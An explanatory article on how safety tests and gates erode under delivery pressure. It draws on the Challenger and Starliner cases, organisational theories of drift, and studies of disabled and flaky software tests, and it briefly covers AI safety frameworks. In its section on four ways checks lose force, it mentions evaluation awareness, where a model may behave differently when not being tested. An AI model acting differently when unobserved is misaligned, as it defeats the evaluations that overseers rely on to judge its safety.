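# How safety test suites erode under delivery pressure in software and AI organizations

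## What counts as a safety test, and how one loses its force

Safety tests are the checks a product should pass before people depend on it. Organizations under deadline pressure often let these checks weaken, usually without deciding to. In one of the best-documented cases, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's space shuttle booster rockets, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle in July 1985 after an inspection showed that a rubber seal in one booster had never sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, including the Challenger launch on January 28 of that year, which killed all seven crew members.

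A safety test suite is the set of tests, evaluations, alarms and checks that a product should pass before or during use. The term covers a programmer's automated tests, the alarm on a hospital monitor and a pilot's checklist. Some checks have a gate, which is a rule that blocks a change or a release until the check has passed. The launch constraint on Challenger was a gate. It applied to the booster's nozzle joint, and the leak that destroyed the shuttle came from a different joint that also relied on a pair of rubber O-rings. The constraint would still have kept the shuttle on the ground if it had not been waived. Delivery pressure is pressure from deadlines, competitors or budgets to release sooner than the planned checks allow.

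### Where the gates stand

Most software teams practise continuous integration, which means they build and test their software automatically after each change. For example, when a programmer changes how a hospital infusion pump calculates a dose, a server builds the new version and runs the tests, perhaps thousands of them. One of these checks that the pump never exceeds its maximum rate. If that test fails, the server blocks the change from being merged into the shared code.

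The programmer can get past this gate by fixing the code, but there are usually other ways. The programmer can rewrite the test to expect the new behavior, or disable it so that it stays in the code base but no longer runs. If the test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code, rerunning it may be enough. The team can also quarantine the test, which means running it apart from the gate so that its failures no longer block anything. Each of these takes minutes, and the person doing it is often the person whose work is late. A colleague normally has to approve the change and a release manager signs off the finished version, but a disabled test produces no failure for either of them to notice.

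An AI model goes through fewer gates, and they come later. Its developer usually has a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which tests the developer runs and what it must do in response to the results. The central tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could give someone serious help in causing severe harm, or cause it on its own. Many of these evaluations have a rule-out threshold, a score below which the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability. An external evaluator, an organization outside the developer, may also test the model. It has a testing window, which runs from its first access to the date its results are due and is sometimes short.

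Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold does not ship until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI publishes its test results in a system card. The leaders who decide on deployment also run the business, which has a commercial interest in the release. These details may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic has given the Long-Term Benefit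 Trust, a body outside its management, some power over how the evidence is reviewed, but that power does not include a say over the release. Since April 2026, the trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy log (2026).

### Erosion and retirement

Teams should delete some tests. If the pump loses a feature, the tests for that feature should go too, because obsolete tests take up time that the remaining tests need. Erosion, by contrast, is a lasting loss of a check's power to detect or stop problems, without a decision that the check is no longer needed. Erosion and justified deletion can look identical from outside, because in both cases a test has stopped running.

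A workable criterion is whether someone who does not answer for the deadline made a recorded decision and gave a reason. Mulloy's waivers had a reason. He told the Presidential Commission that each review considered whether the latest damage stayed within past experience and whether earlier analysis still held. The record is poor, because the two levels of NASA management above Marshall, Mulloy's space center, apparently did not know that the constraint existed, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to them. The waivers also clearly fail the requirement that the decision-maker not answer for the deadline, because Mulloy had "ultimate responsibility" for getting the boosters ready to launch and alone decided whether the constraint would stop a launch.

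The criterion has a precedent in the investigation of NASA's next shuttle disaster, the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. It would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost and would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal.

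A waiver can still meet this criterion. A time-limited exemption easily can, since it permits operation with a check out of service only until a fixed date and requires operation to stop after that. Mulloy's waiver had no such date, and one flight's waiver led to the next. The criterion can also get individual cases wrong because it covers only how a check was removed, so someone still has to judge whether the check was any good. An engineer may quietly delete a useless test and do no harm, and an independent official may sign a foolish waiver that is properly documented.

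### Four ways a check loses force

A check can lose its force because nobody runs it, nobody believes the result, people carry it out only on paper, or it no longer measures what it should. All four happened in some form with the booster joint.

In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests of the shuttle's booster joint, including motor firings with propellant at 40 to 90°F. The shuttle program replied that tests already finished or under way satisfied the intent of the request. Challenger later launched at 36°F. Programmers do something similar on a much smaller scale when they disable a test, and researchers have counted how often that happens.

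A safety test can lose its force when people don't believe its result. In 1977 Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's boosters, pumped a motor case full of water to simulate the pressure of ignition. According to the design analysis, the joint would close under pressure, but it opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers did not think this proved that there would be a significant problem, and they scheduled no further tests to settle the question. Disbelief can also build up through repetition, as in alert fatigue, where people respond less to warnings after many that needed no action.

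A safety test can lose its force on paper when someone records a problem as closed before it is fixed. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a request to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his team was still working out how to fix it. When the chairman of the Presidential Commission later asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the Challenger launch, someone entered the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake, but it kept the launch constraint from coming up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review. Checklist decay is the everyday form of this, in which people gradually stop carrying out a checklist's steps and only record them as done.

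After assembling a joint, technicians did a leak check by pumping gas between the two O-rings to confirm that they held. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty packed into the joint could hold the pressure by itself, so a joint could pass even if its primary ring did not seal. NASA raised the pressure to 200, which was enough to blow through the putty, but holes in the putty let hot gas reach the rings in flight. The share of flights with O-ring damage or leakage at the nozzle joint rose from 12 to 56 percent after NASA doubled the pressure of the check there from 50 to 100 pounds, and to 88 percent after the move to 200. This check was weak from the start, so it is more an example of bad measurement than of erosion. AI evaluations can lose their meaning over time in two ways. One is saturation, when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them or rule anything out.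 The other is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, because a model with that ability may behave differently when it is not being tested.

Distinguishing the four is useful because a fix for one may not fix the others. For example, requiring every test to run would not have solved the problem with the putty.

### Normalization of deviance

The best-known explanation of this gradual process comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book on the Challenger launch made the phrase "normalization of deviance" famous. It means that people come to accept departures from a rule because nothing bad followed the earlier ones. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers who broke rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed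 it.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces the mechanism to the pattern of evidence over time. Some signals were mixed. A flight came back with damage and the next one with little or none, so engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. In January 1985, for example, a flight launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and hot gas got past primary seals. Thiokol noted that the temperature change had been the worst in Florida's history. Eventually damage became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

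The joint's designers had expected no damage to the rings. Once damage appeared, engineers calculated that a ring that sealed would lose at most 0.090 inches and would still hold after losing 0.095, a margin of about five percent. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Then a nozzle ring on a flight in April 1985 lost 0.171 inches because it had never sealed, which the calculation had not allowed for. That finding led to the launch constraint.

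NASA held a four-tier review before each launch that was adversarial by design and open to all. Vaughan argues that these reviews approved the slide in standards rather than stopping it because every tier depended on the project engineers' own analysis. The internal safety office could not run its own tests, and it got its money and authority from the organization it was supposed to watch.

If this is right, accepted limits should widen each time a departure from them passes without incident, and investigators should find orderly procedures and sincere belief, with little concealment. The record shows the limits widening, but the evidence of sincere belief is mixed. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned management in writing that a repeat of the April failure in the wrong joint could kill a crew. In October Thiokol's R. V. Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling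 had come to think that the company should ship no more motors until it had a fix. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Some of the people who knew the joint best never accepted the damage as normal, though those who controlled the gate did.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Another explanation doesn't require anyone to change their mind about what is safe. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as moving within three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers ask for savings to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both push the work toward the limit of safe operation. Through small daily variations in their work, which Rasmussen compared to the movement of gas molecules,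 people keep finding shortcuts that seem harmless.

Hazardous systems have backups, so the failure of one defense has no immediate, visible effect and seems harmless. For that reason, Rasmussen expected layered defenses to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates. Suppose that developers introduce ten dangerous defects a year, and that three independent checks each catch nine defects in ten. One defect in a thousand gets through, or about one a century. If one of the checks stops working, one in a hundred gets through, or about one a decade. The product is then ten times as dangerous, but the team will probably go years without any sign of it.

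The erosion gets worse when different departments are responsible for the checks. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each been saving money or time, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

The model predicts that punishing whoever made the last mistake will not help much, because another ordinary variation would have set off the same accident later. It also predicts that extra safety margin tends to get used up and that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps pushing. Rasmussen put more hope in making the boundary visible to the people working near it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. This supports the model's logic but is weaker evidence about real organizations,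 because the modelers built the simulation from his concepts.

The two explanations overlap, and Vaughan also gives production pressure a large role, but they probably differ on what happens when the pressure lifts. On Rasmussen's account the drift should then slow down, while on Vaughan's a practice that people have come to regard as normal could easily outlast the deadline that produced it.

### The trouble with hindsight

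People nearly always apply these ideas after an accident, when drift is easy to see. Rasmussen drew on court reports about the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. He did not compare them with plants that faced the same pressures and stayed safe, so we can't tell from these cases how often drift occurs without causing an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen also point out that once investigators have explained an accident as fitting an existing theory, that accident cannot count as evidence against the theory.

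The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the Challenger pattern again in the Columbia disaster. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for years, including from one particular spot on 10 percent of the flights with visible evidence. The board's finding is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and the board compared its findings directly with Vaughan's earlier work. Vaughan also concedes that neither the seals nor the foam were the danger signals they later seemed, since every mission had anomalies. And NASA did halt flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. A theory of drift has to predict which faults an organization will come to accept. Vaughan's answer is the ambiguous ones that the vehicle seems to tolerate, which is plausible but leaves a lot of room for judgment.

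NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch. They looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. Including the flights without damage would have shown them that all 4 flights at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

To evaluate theories of drift, researchers also need records of whether checks weakened or held in organizations where nothing has gone wrong. Software is a good source because version-control systems keep a dated record of the changes programmers make to their tests, whether or not anything later breaks.

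## How deadlines lead to skipped and disabled tests

In a traditional software project, testing is the last big job before release. If the programmers finish three weeks late and the release date doesn't move, the testers lose three weeks. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure most often affects testing and other quality checks, partly because testing comes so late. Rushed code also tends to have more bugs, so it needs more testing just when there is less time for it. Teams that test as they go should have less of a problem, though some also cut testing when they fall behind. The review cites one estimate that 60 to 80 percent of software projects run late.

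Someone then has to decide what to leave out, and a test is a tempting choice. Everyone can see when a test takes two days of an engineer's time or blocks this afternoon's release, but nobody can point to a failure that never happened because of it. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They found that most organizations reward last-minute rescues rather than the work that prevents the crisis.

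Skipping a test usually has no immediate consequence either. Suppose that one release in fifty contains a fault that only this test would catch. A team that stops running it has an even chance of getting through 34 releases without shipping such a fault. By then the people who remember why the test existed may have left, and the clean record looks like proof that the test was a waste of time. Engineers at NASA drew a similar conclusion from shuttle flights that came back safely with damaged O-rings.

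### The capability trap

A team might skip tests for one deadline and return to its normal practice afterwards, but organizations often fail to return. Repenning and Sterman, two management researchers at MIT, investigated why through more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and oil. They called the pattern they found the "capability trap."

In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability builds up slowly through maintenance, training and improvement, and it decays without upkeep. A manager who is behind target can push people to work more or can improve the process. The effect of improvement lasts longer, but it may take months or years to raise output, so managers tend to push. Once people can't work any more overtime, the extra hours have to come out of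 upkeep.

Taking time away from upkeep raises output immediately, while capability falls only later. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period." When capability drops, the team misses its targets again and takes still more time away from upkeep, until people are working harder than before and producing less.

In an invented example, a team spends 30 hours a week on new features and 10 hours maintaining its tests. It moves the 10 hours to features, and output rises by a third. Without test upkeep, each hour of work then produces 2 percent less every week, because the programmers spend more time chasing bugs that the tests used to catch. Weekly output stays above its old level through week 15, and total output since the change stays above what it would have been through week 31. If the deadline is three months away and nothing after it matters, the team is right to cut test upkeep,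 but the people working on the next release will be slowed down by the bugs.

Managers often don't notice the shortcuts workers take under pressure. Repenning and Sterman illustrate why with a manager who wants six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure threefold. Workers also have good reasons to hide their shortcuts. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects and hoped that someone else's would come out first.

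The theory is persuasive, but Repenning and Sterman built it from the same kind of cases they use to illustrate it, so those cases do little to test it. Most of their examples also come from factories and product development. Their closest software example is an engineer who skips documentation and regrets it when the bugs come in. The theory's structure still applies easily to test suites, because tests also need upkeep and decay slowly, but any numbers would be guesswork.

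Kuutila and colleagues describe one study that comes close to a trial in software. A large software company added unassigned time after each several-week stretch of development, when programmers stopped coding and reviewed where things stood. The teams with this spare time kept to their schedules better and met their release dates, as the theory predicts.

### What time pressure does to software work

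Kuutila and colleagues also tallied the studies that measured actual results. Under time pressure, quality fell in nine studies and rose in three. Work got faster in seven, faster only up to a point in two, and slower in two. They conclude that small to moderate pressure makes development more efficient, but that pressure generally lowers quality.

The count is crude because it includes results that could easily be chance. One of the nine studies that found lower quality had a p-value of 0.4, meaning that if pressure made no difference, a gap at least that big would appear about 40 percent of the time. Two of the three studies that found the opposite had even weaker evidence. Kuutila and colleagues also warn that researchers who find no effect may have a harder time getting published.

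In an experiment on manual testing by Mäntylä and Itkonen, testers with less time found fewer defects each but more per hour. Several hurried testers together could find roughly the same number of defects with 59 percent less effort. In another experiment, time pressure had no detectable effect on the quality of the test cases that students wrote. So hurried people don't necessarily test badly, at least for the length of an experiment. The harm probably comes mostly from doing less testing, and Kuutila and colleagues suspect the same about the drop in quality generally.

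Some company data also suggests that a tight schedule can be harmless. One study found no more defects in projects with expedited schedules than in other projects. Another study, of 66 projects, found that some budget pressure shortened the work but too much lengthened it. A survey of software teams found that pressure stopped hurting teamwork when managers were good at pacing and coordinating tasks.

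When time pressure does hurt their work, developers describe what they drop fairly consistently. In interviews, they said they cut back on unit tests (small automated tests of single pieces of code) and mostly stopped tidying up old code. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75 percent of answers named time pressure as an obstacle. A telecom company blamed it for 40 percent of defects. I would not rely heavily on these numbers, since lack of time is one of the more comfortable explanations for a bug.

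Developers also misjudge how much they test. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, monitored 2,443 developers through plugins in their code editors over two and a half years. Half of the developers did no testing in their editors, and most programming sessions ended without a test run. Developers spent about a quarter of their time on tests but believed they spent half. The plugins missed tests that ran elsewhere, such as on a continuous integration server, so some developers who seemed not to test probably did. Still, the gap between belief and behavior is a reason to prefer activity records over surveys.

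### Continuous integration theater

Continuous integration should help, because the server runs the tests after each change, however busy people are. But it can only run tests that someone has written, and people can ignore the results. Practitioners call it "continuous integration theater" when a team has the tools but doesn't follow the practice.

*Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,270 open-source projects, using records from 2012 to 2016. In 85 percent of them, at least one broken build (one where the software fails to compile or fails its tests) took more than four days to fix. That figure depends heavily on the cutoff. The researchers had no outside standard, so they chose four days because about a quarter of the broken builds in their sample lasted longer. If those long breaks were spread at random, a project with only seven broken builds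 would have an 87 percent chance of at least one. The average project had about 420 builds, so a single slow repair is weak evidence of how it usually handled broken builds.

Large Java projects took two days on average to fix a broken build and fixed at least half of their broken builds within a day, while very small projects took about 20 days. Felidré and colleagues suggest that large projects have more people available to fix a build and more users affected when it breaks. A small volunteer project often has no firm release date, so its broken builds probably reflect a shortage of people rather than deadline pressure.

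Some projects had very few tests to run. Felidré and colleagues found figures for 51 projects on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. The average was 78 percent, but the Android app ConnectBot had 4 percent, so a passing build there meant very little. ConnectBot's coverage later jumped to 29 percent in a single change because the programmer had excluded some directories from the build, which raised the percentage without necessarily testing anything new.

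A test suite can be sparse without eroding. Felidré and colleagues revisited three other Java projects with low coverage and found that between 2016 and 2019 coverage rose in two and stayed level in one.

*Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022), a later comparison of projects with good and bad habits, gives a sense of how people work around an unreliable server. A developer in one of the projects with bad habits wrote about the service that ran its tests, "Travis CI is being derpy again so whenever that decides to work." Developers in the projects with good habits also complained, but less.

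### What happens to disabled tests

*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on erosion itself. It covers 122,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) made from January 2015 to January 2020 in 15 popular open-source Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Cassandra. A Java programmer can disable a test by adding a label that makes the server skip it, removing the label that marks it as a test, or turning its code into a comment. Kim and colleagues wrote a tool that detects all three methods and follows each test through later versions. They checked 584 of its results by hand and found that 97 percent were correct.

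Over the five years, developers disabled tests 3,111 times, 19 percent more often than they made routine changes to test code such as renaming. They disabled some tests more than once, so the total covers 3,017 separate tests.

| What happened to the test | Number | Share | Median time disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers re-enabled it | 918 | 30% | 39 days |
| Developers deleted it | 848 | 28% | 92 days |
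| It was still disabled | 1,251 | 41% | 793 days so far |

Developers therefore tend to re-enable a disabled test within weeks or not at all. Of the changes that re-enabled tests, 58 percent left the test itself unchanged, so in those cases the test had not needed repair.

To find out why developers disabled tests, two of the researchers read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of 349 disabled tests. In about 40 percent of cases, the developers were hiding a failure. Usually they had found a bug and disabled the failing test while they worked on the bug, which is sensible if they remember to re-enable the test. In 42 cases the test was flaky, and developers re-enabled only 7 of those tests. In another 24 percent of cases, developers mostly disabled tests as a precaution while working on new features, and they re-enabled about half of them.

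About 11 percent were tests that someone was supposed to run by hand. For example, the developers of Flink, a system for processing streams of data, disabled some speed tests and left a note to run them before each release. Those checks now depend on somebody remembering them at the busiest time of the cycle, and Kim and colleagues could not tell whether anybody ran them.

For 68 percent of the sampled tests that stayed off, developers had already fixed the issue that led them to disable the test. Another 10 percent were off because of an unresolved issue, and the other 22 percent had no entry in the project's issue tracker. If the sample is representative, roughly 850 of the 1,251 tests were off for a reason that no longer applied. Some may have been useless anyway, but nobody seems to have decided that. One remedy is to give each disabled test an expiry date.

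The study's evidence on deadlines is much weaker. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers disable tests to meet deadlines, but their classification of reasons does not include deadlines. They had to infer motives from written records, and a programmer who disables a test an hour before release may not write down why. They found no explanation for 32 of the sampled tests. They also studied only open-source Java projects, where delivery pressure may be lower than in a company with a contract to fulfil. They did not measure how many bugs went undetected because tests were disabled.

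### Test suites that grow

The test suites grew overall, despite the disabled tests. Test code in the 15 systems increased from 1.4 million lines in 2015 to 3.3 million in 2020, while the rest of their code grew by only about 55 percent.

In *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems*, Bailey and Cadar studied nine long-lived C and C++ projects, including Git and Curl, over a combined 78 years of development. Here too, all nine test suites grew, and coverage rose in most of the projects. The developers of the text editor Vim added over 30,000 lines of tests in about 18 months and quadrupled their suite. Seven of the nine projects now use continuous integration, up from almost none a decade earlier.

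However, Bailey and Cadar found that a significant number of individual changes came with poor tests or none. In most of the projects, the tests still exercised less than half of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take. Coverage gates can also miss gradual losses. Vim's developers set theirs to tolerate drops of less than 0.05 percent, because coverage varies a little anyway. A hundred drops of 0.04 points would lower coverage by four points without triggering the gate. This is unlikely to happen to Vim, because its developers have added so many tests, but a team under more pressure could lose a lot of coverage this way.

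In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha found almost no sign that developers delete failing tests. One might expect such deletions if deadlines led developers to get rid of inconvenient tests. The researchers confirmed 24,431 deleted tests by hand in seven projects. In the six projects where they looked at reasons, 91.4 percent of the deleted tests were obsolete because developers had also deleted the code being tested. Another 7 percent were passing when developers deleted them. Only 1.6 percent were failing, and all of those were placeholders in a single project.

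Even the deletions of passing tests were mostly harmless. A fifth of them reduced coverage or the number of deliberately planted bugs that the remaining tests could catch, and these made up about 1.4 percent of all deletions in those projects. Bhatta and colleagues also saw no clear pattern across years or release versions, which is some evidence against deadlines as a main cause of deletion. However, they grouped deletions by version and did not check whether they clustered in the last days before a release.

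Developers seem to delete tests mostly for good reasons. Disabling tests is more worrying. It feels less risky to disable a failing test than to delete it, because the code is still there and anyone can re-enable it later.

### Starliner's 25-hour test

The records of these projects show what happened to the tests, but an accident is more useful for learning what the missing ones would have caught. On December 20, 2019, Boeing launched Starliner, a capsule for taking NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, on its first orbital test flight, with nobody on board. After separating from its rocket, the capsule should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit. It didn't, because its mission clock was 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews' *Starliner in orbit*. The software treated the engine burn as if it had happened hours earlier. Controllers eventually commanded the burn from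 the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports how John Mulholland, Boeing's program manager, explained the capsule's timing error. Starliner had copied the time from the rocket's computer hours before launch instead of waiting for the final countdown. Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which built the rocket, had simulated the launch together, but they ended the simulation when the capsule separated, before the engine burn due about half an hour after liftoff. Mulholland said that running the test for "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error.

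Boeing never ran the whole mission as one test. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team thought it more logical to test the flight in pieces. The team also did not think the clock was very important. But the capsule set its clock in one piece of the mission and relied on it in the next, so testing each piece separately could miss a clock error.

The failure led engineers to review the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit, and they found a worse problem. The service module, which carries the capsule's main thrusters, had the wrong thruster settings for the moment after it detached from the crew module. It could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Boeing sent up a correction before the return to Earth.

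Boeing had also tested the thruster software, but with an emulator that simulated the propulsion controller, because the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings. The emulator did not have the correct settings, so even a 25-hour run with it would have missed the error. A full test, or even a slightly longer partial one, would have caught the clock problem, but catching the thruster problem also required the right hardware.

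In March 2020, NASA said that Boeing would improve its end-to-end testing of Starliner and use emulators close enough to the real system to expose problems. By July, the review team that NASA and Boeing set up had made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight.

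It is less clear whether delivery pressure caused the gap. GPS Daily's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure* notes that Boeing and its competitor SpaceX were years behind schedule and that NASA was under pressure to stop relying on Russian capsules. Mulholland denied that the team had knowingly taken shortcuts. The most suggestive detail is that Boeing ran the test with an emulator while the real controller was away instead of waiting for it to come back. That looks like a schedule decision, though Mulholland did not describe it as one. Starliner is a case of a skipped test rather than an eroded one, since there is no sign that Boeing had once run a full test and then dropped it.

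Boeing has since introduced a full mission rehearsal, the kind of test that would have caught the 2019 clock error. It ran for over 100 hours before the second uncrewed flight in 2022 and again before the first flight with astronauts, according to Ex Terra's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team*. The crewed flight launched in June 2024, and propulsion problems stretched a mission of 8 to 14 days to 93. A software rehearsal cannot show whether the thrusters will hold up in space. NASA (2026) later placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in qualifying parts for flight, and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

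## How flaky tests teach people to ignore failures

A test that runs after every change doesn't protect anyone if people have stopped believing its failures. In software, this often happens because of flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code. Programmers learn that most failures go away when they rerun the test, so they start ignoring failures and eventually ignore one caused by a real bug.

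### Why the same code passes and fails

Many flaky tests fail because of timing. Suppose a test sends an infusion pump's software a command to start a dose, waits one second, and checks that the dose has started. The software normally takes half a second, but on a busy server it may take two, and then the test fails although the pump works. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues examined the repairs of 134 flaky tests at Microsoft in *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*. In 78 percent of them, the test had not waited properly for something to finish.

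Other tests depend on the order in which they run. If one test leaves a patient's record in a shared database, a second test that expects an empty database will fail only when it runs after the first. Microsoft's build system always runs the tests in a module in alphabetical order, and Lam and colleagues found no order problems among the 134 repairs. In an earlier study of open-source projects, where the order can vary, order problems accounted for 12 percent.

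Equipment can also cause flaky tests. The practitioners Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, 14 in all, blamed test databases with too little memory, a bad batch of memory chips, and phones that might update themselves during a test. One developer's project failed its tests for five days at the start of every month because of a mistake in handling time.

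Flaky tests sometimes fail because the product itself is faulty. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, used three language models to sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. The largest group, 23 percent, involved simultaneous operations that interfered with one another. Another 16 percent ran into time limits, and in 8 percent one test disturbed another. In 6 percent, the defect was in the database. At Microsoft, about 12 percent of repairs to flaky tests changed the product's own code. Most flaky failures are therefore probably false alarms, but a team that dismisses them all will miss some real defects. Tests of applications built on AI models can also be flaky because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

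### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even if each test rarely fails falsely, a large suite can fail often when nothing is wrong. If a suite has n independent tests and each fails falsely with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 tests and a false-failure rate of 1.5 percent per test, 78 percent of runs would fail falsely.

Suppose that one change in 100 has a real fault, and that such a fault always makes the suite fail. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 then produce a real red (failing) result. About 7,700 of the other 9,900 also come out red. Only 1.3 percent of the red results are real, so a programmer who ignores all of them will be right about 99 times in 100. If each test instead fails falsely once in 10,000 runs, the 9,900 sound changes produce about 99 false alarms, and about half of the red results are real.

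In practice, flaky tests often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75 percent of the flaky tests studied belonged to clusters that tended to fail at the same time, averaging 13.5 tests each. Clustering reduces the number of failed runs, because many false failures land in the same run. In the extreme case where the 100 tests form ten groups of ten and the tests within each group always fail together, the suite fails falsely 14 percent of the time, and about 7 percent of red results are real.

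A few flaky tests can also cause most of the false alarms. If 99 of the 100 tests never fail falsely and the other fails falsely in one run out of ten, about 9 percent of red results are real. That is better than 1.3 percent, but a programmer who sees a red result would still be right to expect a false alarm.

### Google's figures and newer ones

The best-known figures come from *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016), which reported that about 1.5 percent of test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16 percent of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84 percent involved a flaky test. Google's engineers kept repairing flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast.

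A year later, Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, counted about 63,000 flaky tests among 4.2 million in one week, or less than 2 percent. This is probably so much lower than Micco's figure because a test that rarely flakes can easily go a week without flaking. During that week, 0.5 percent of small tests flaked, compared with 14 percent of large ones. People therefore have more reason to distrust large tests, even though these exercise more of the system at once, as a full mission run would have done for Starliner.

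Google's figures are now ten years old, but companies still repeat them, sometimes as new. Atlassian's *Introducing Flaky Test Detection in Bitbucket Tests* presents the 84 percent as a 2026 benchmark from TestDino, but TestDino's *Flaky Test Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) credits it to Google's 2016 post. Atlassian also describes these failures as caused by flakiness, whereas Micco wrote only that a flaky test was involved, and a flaky test can fail because of a real fault. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* presents 16 percent as the share of Google's test failures that were flaky, although Micco gave it as a share of tests.

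There are some newer figures from large companies:

- Atlassian estimates that its developers lose 150,000 hours a year to investigating flaky failures. According to TestDino, flaky tests cause 15 percent of failures in the server code of Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking product, and 21 percent of failures in the main builds of its user interface.
- At GitHub, 1 commit in 11 had at least one red build because of a flaky test in 2020, according to GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020).
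- In six Microsoft projects in July 2019, flaky failures affected between 0.4 and 36 percent of builds. The project at 0.4 percent had recorded 1,453 flaky tests and the one at 36 percent only 176, so the number of flaky tests says little about how much trouble they cause.

*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that attributed 13 percent of failed builds in open-source software to flaky tests. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to judge whether the problem has grown since 2016. Atlassian also had a reason to make the problem look large, because it was promoting a tool for managing flaky tests.

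### Why people rerun failures

A programmer with a deadline can spend hours investigating a failed test or rerun it with almost no effort, and the rerun will usually pass. One chief technology officer told Habchi and colleagues that flaky tests would not matter if the company released software every two weeks, but it released 400 times a day. In a larger survey, more than 60 percent of respondents said flaky tests delayed releases at least sometimes.

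*A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) covered 335 developers and testers, about half of whom saw flaky failures at least once a week. In an earlier survey, *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73 percent of developers said that a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky.

Gruber and Fraser also asked how often people reran a failed test without analyzing it and how often they reran a passed test because they suspected a hidden bug. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), failures scored 2.08 and passes 1.86. They concluded that developers lose more trust in failures than in passes.

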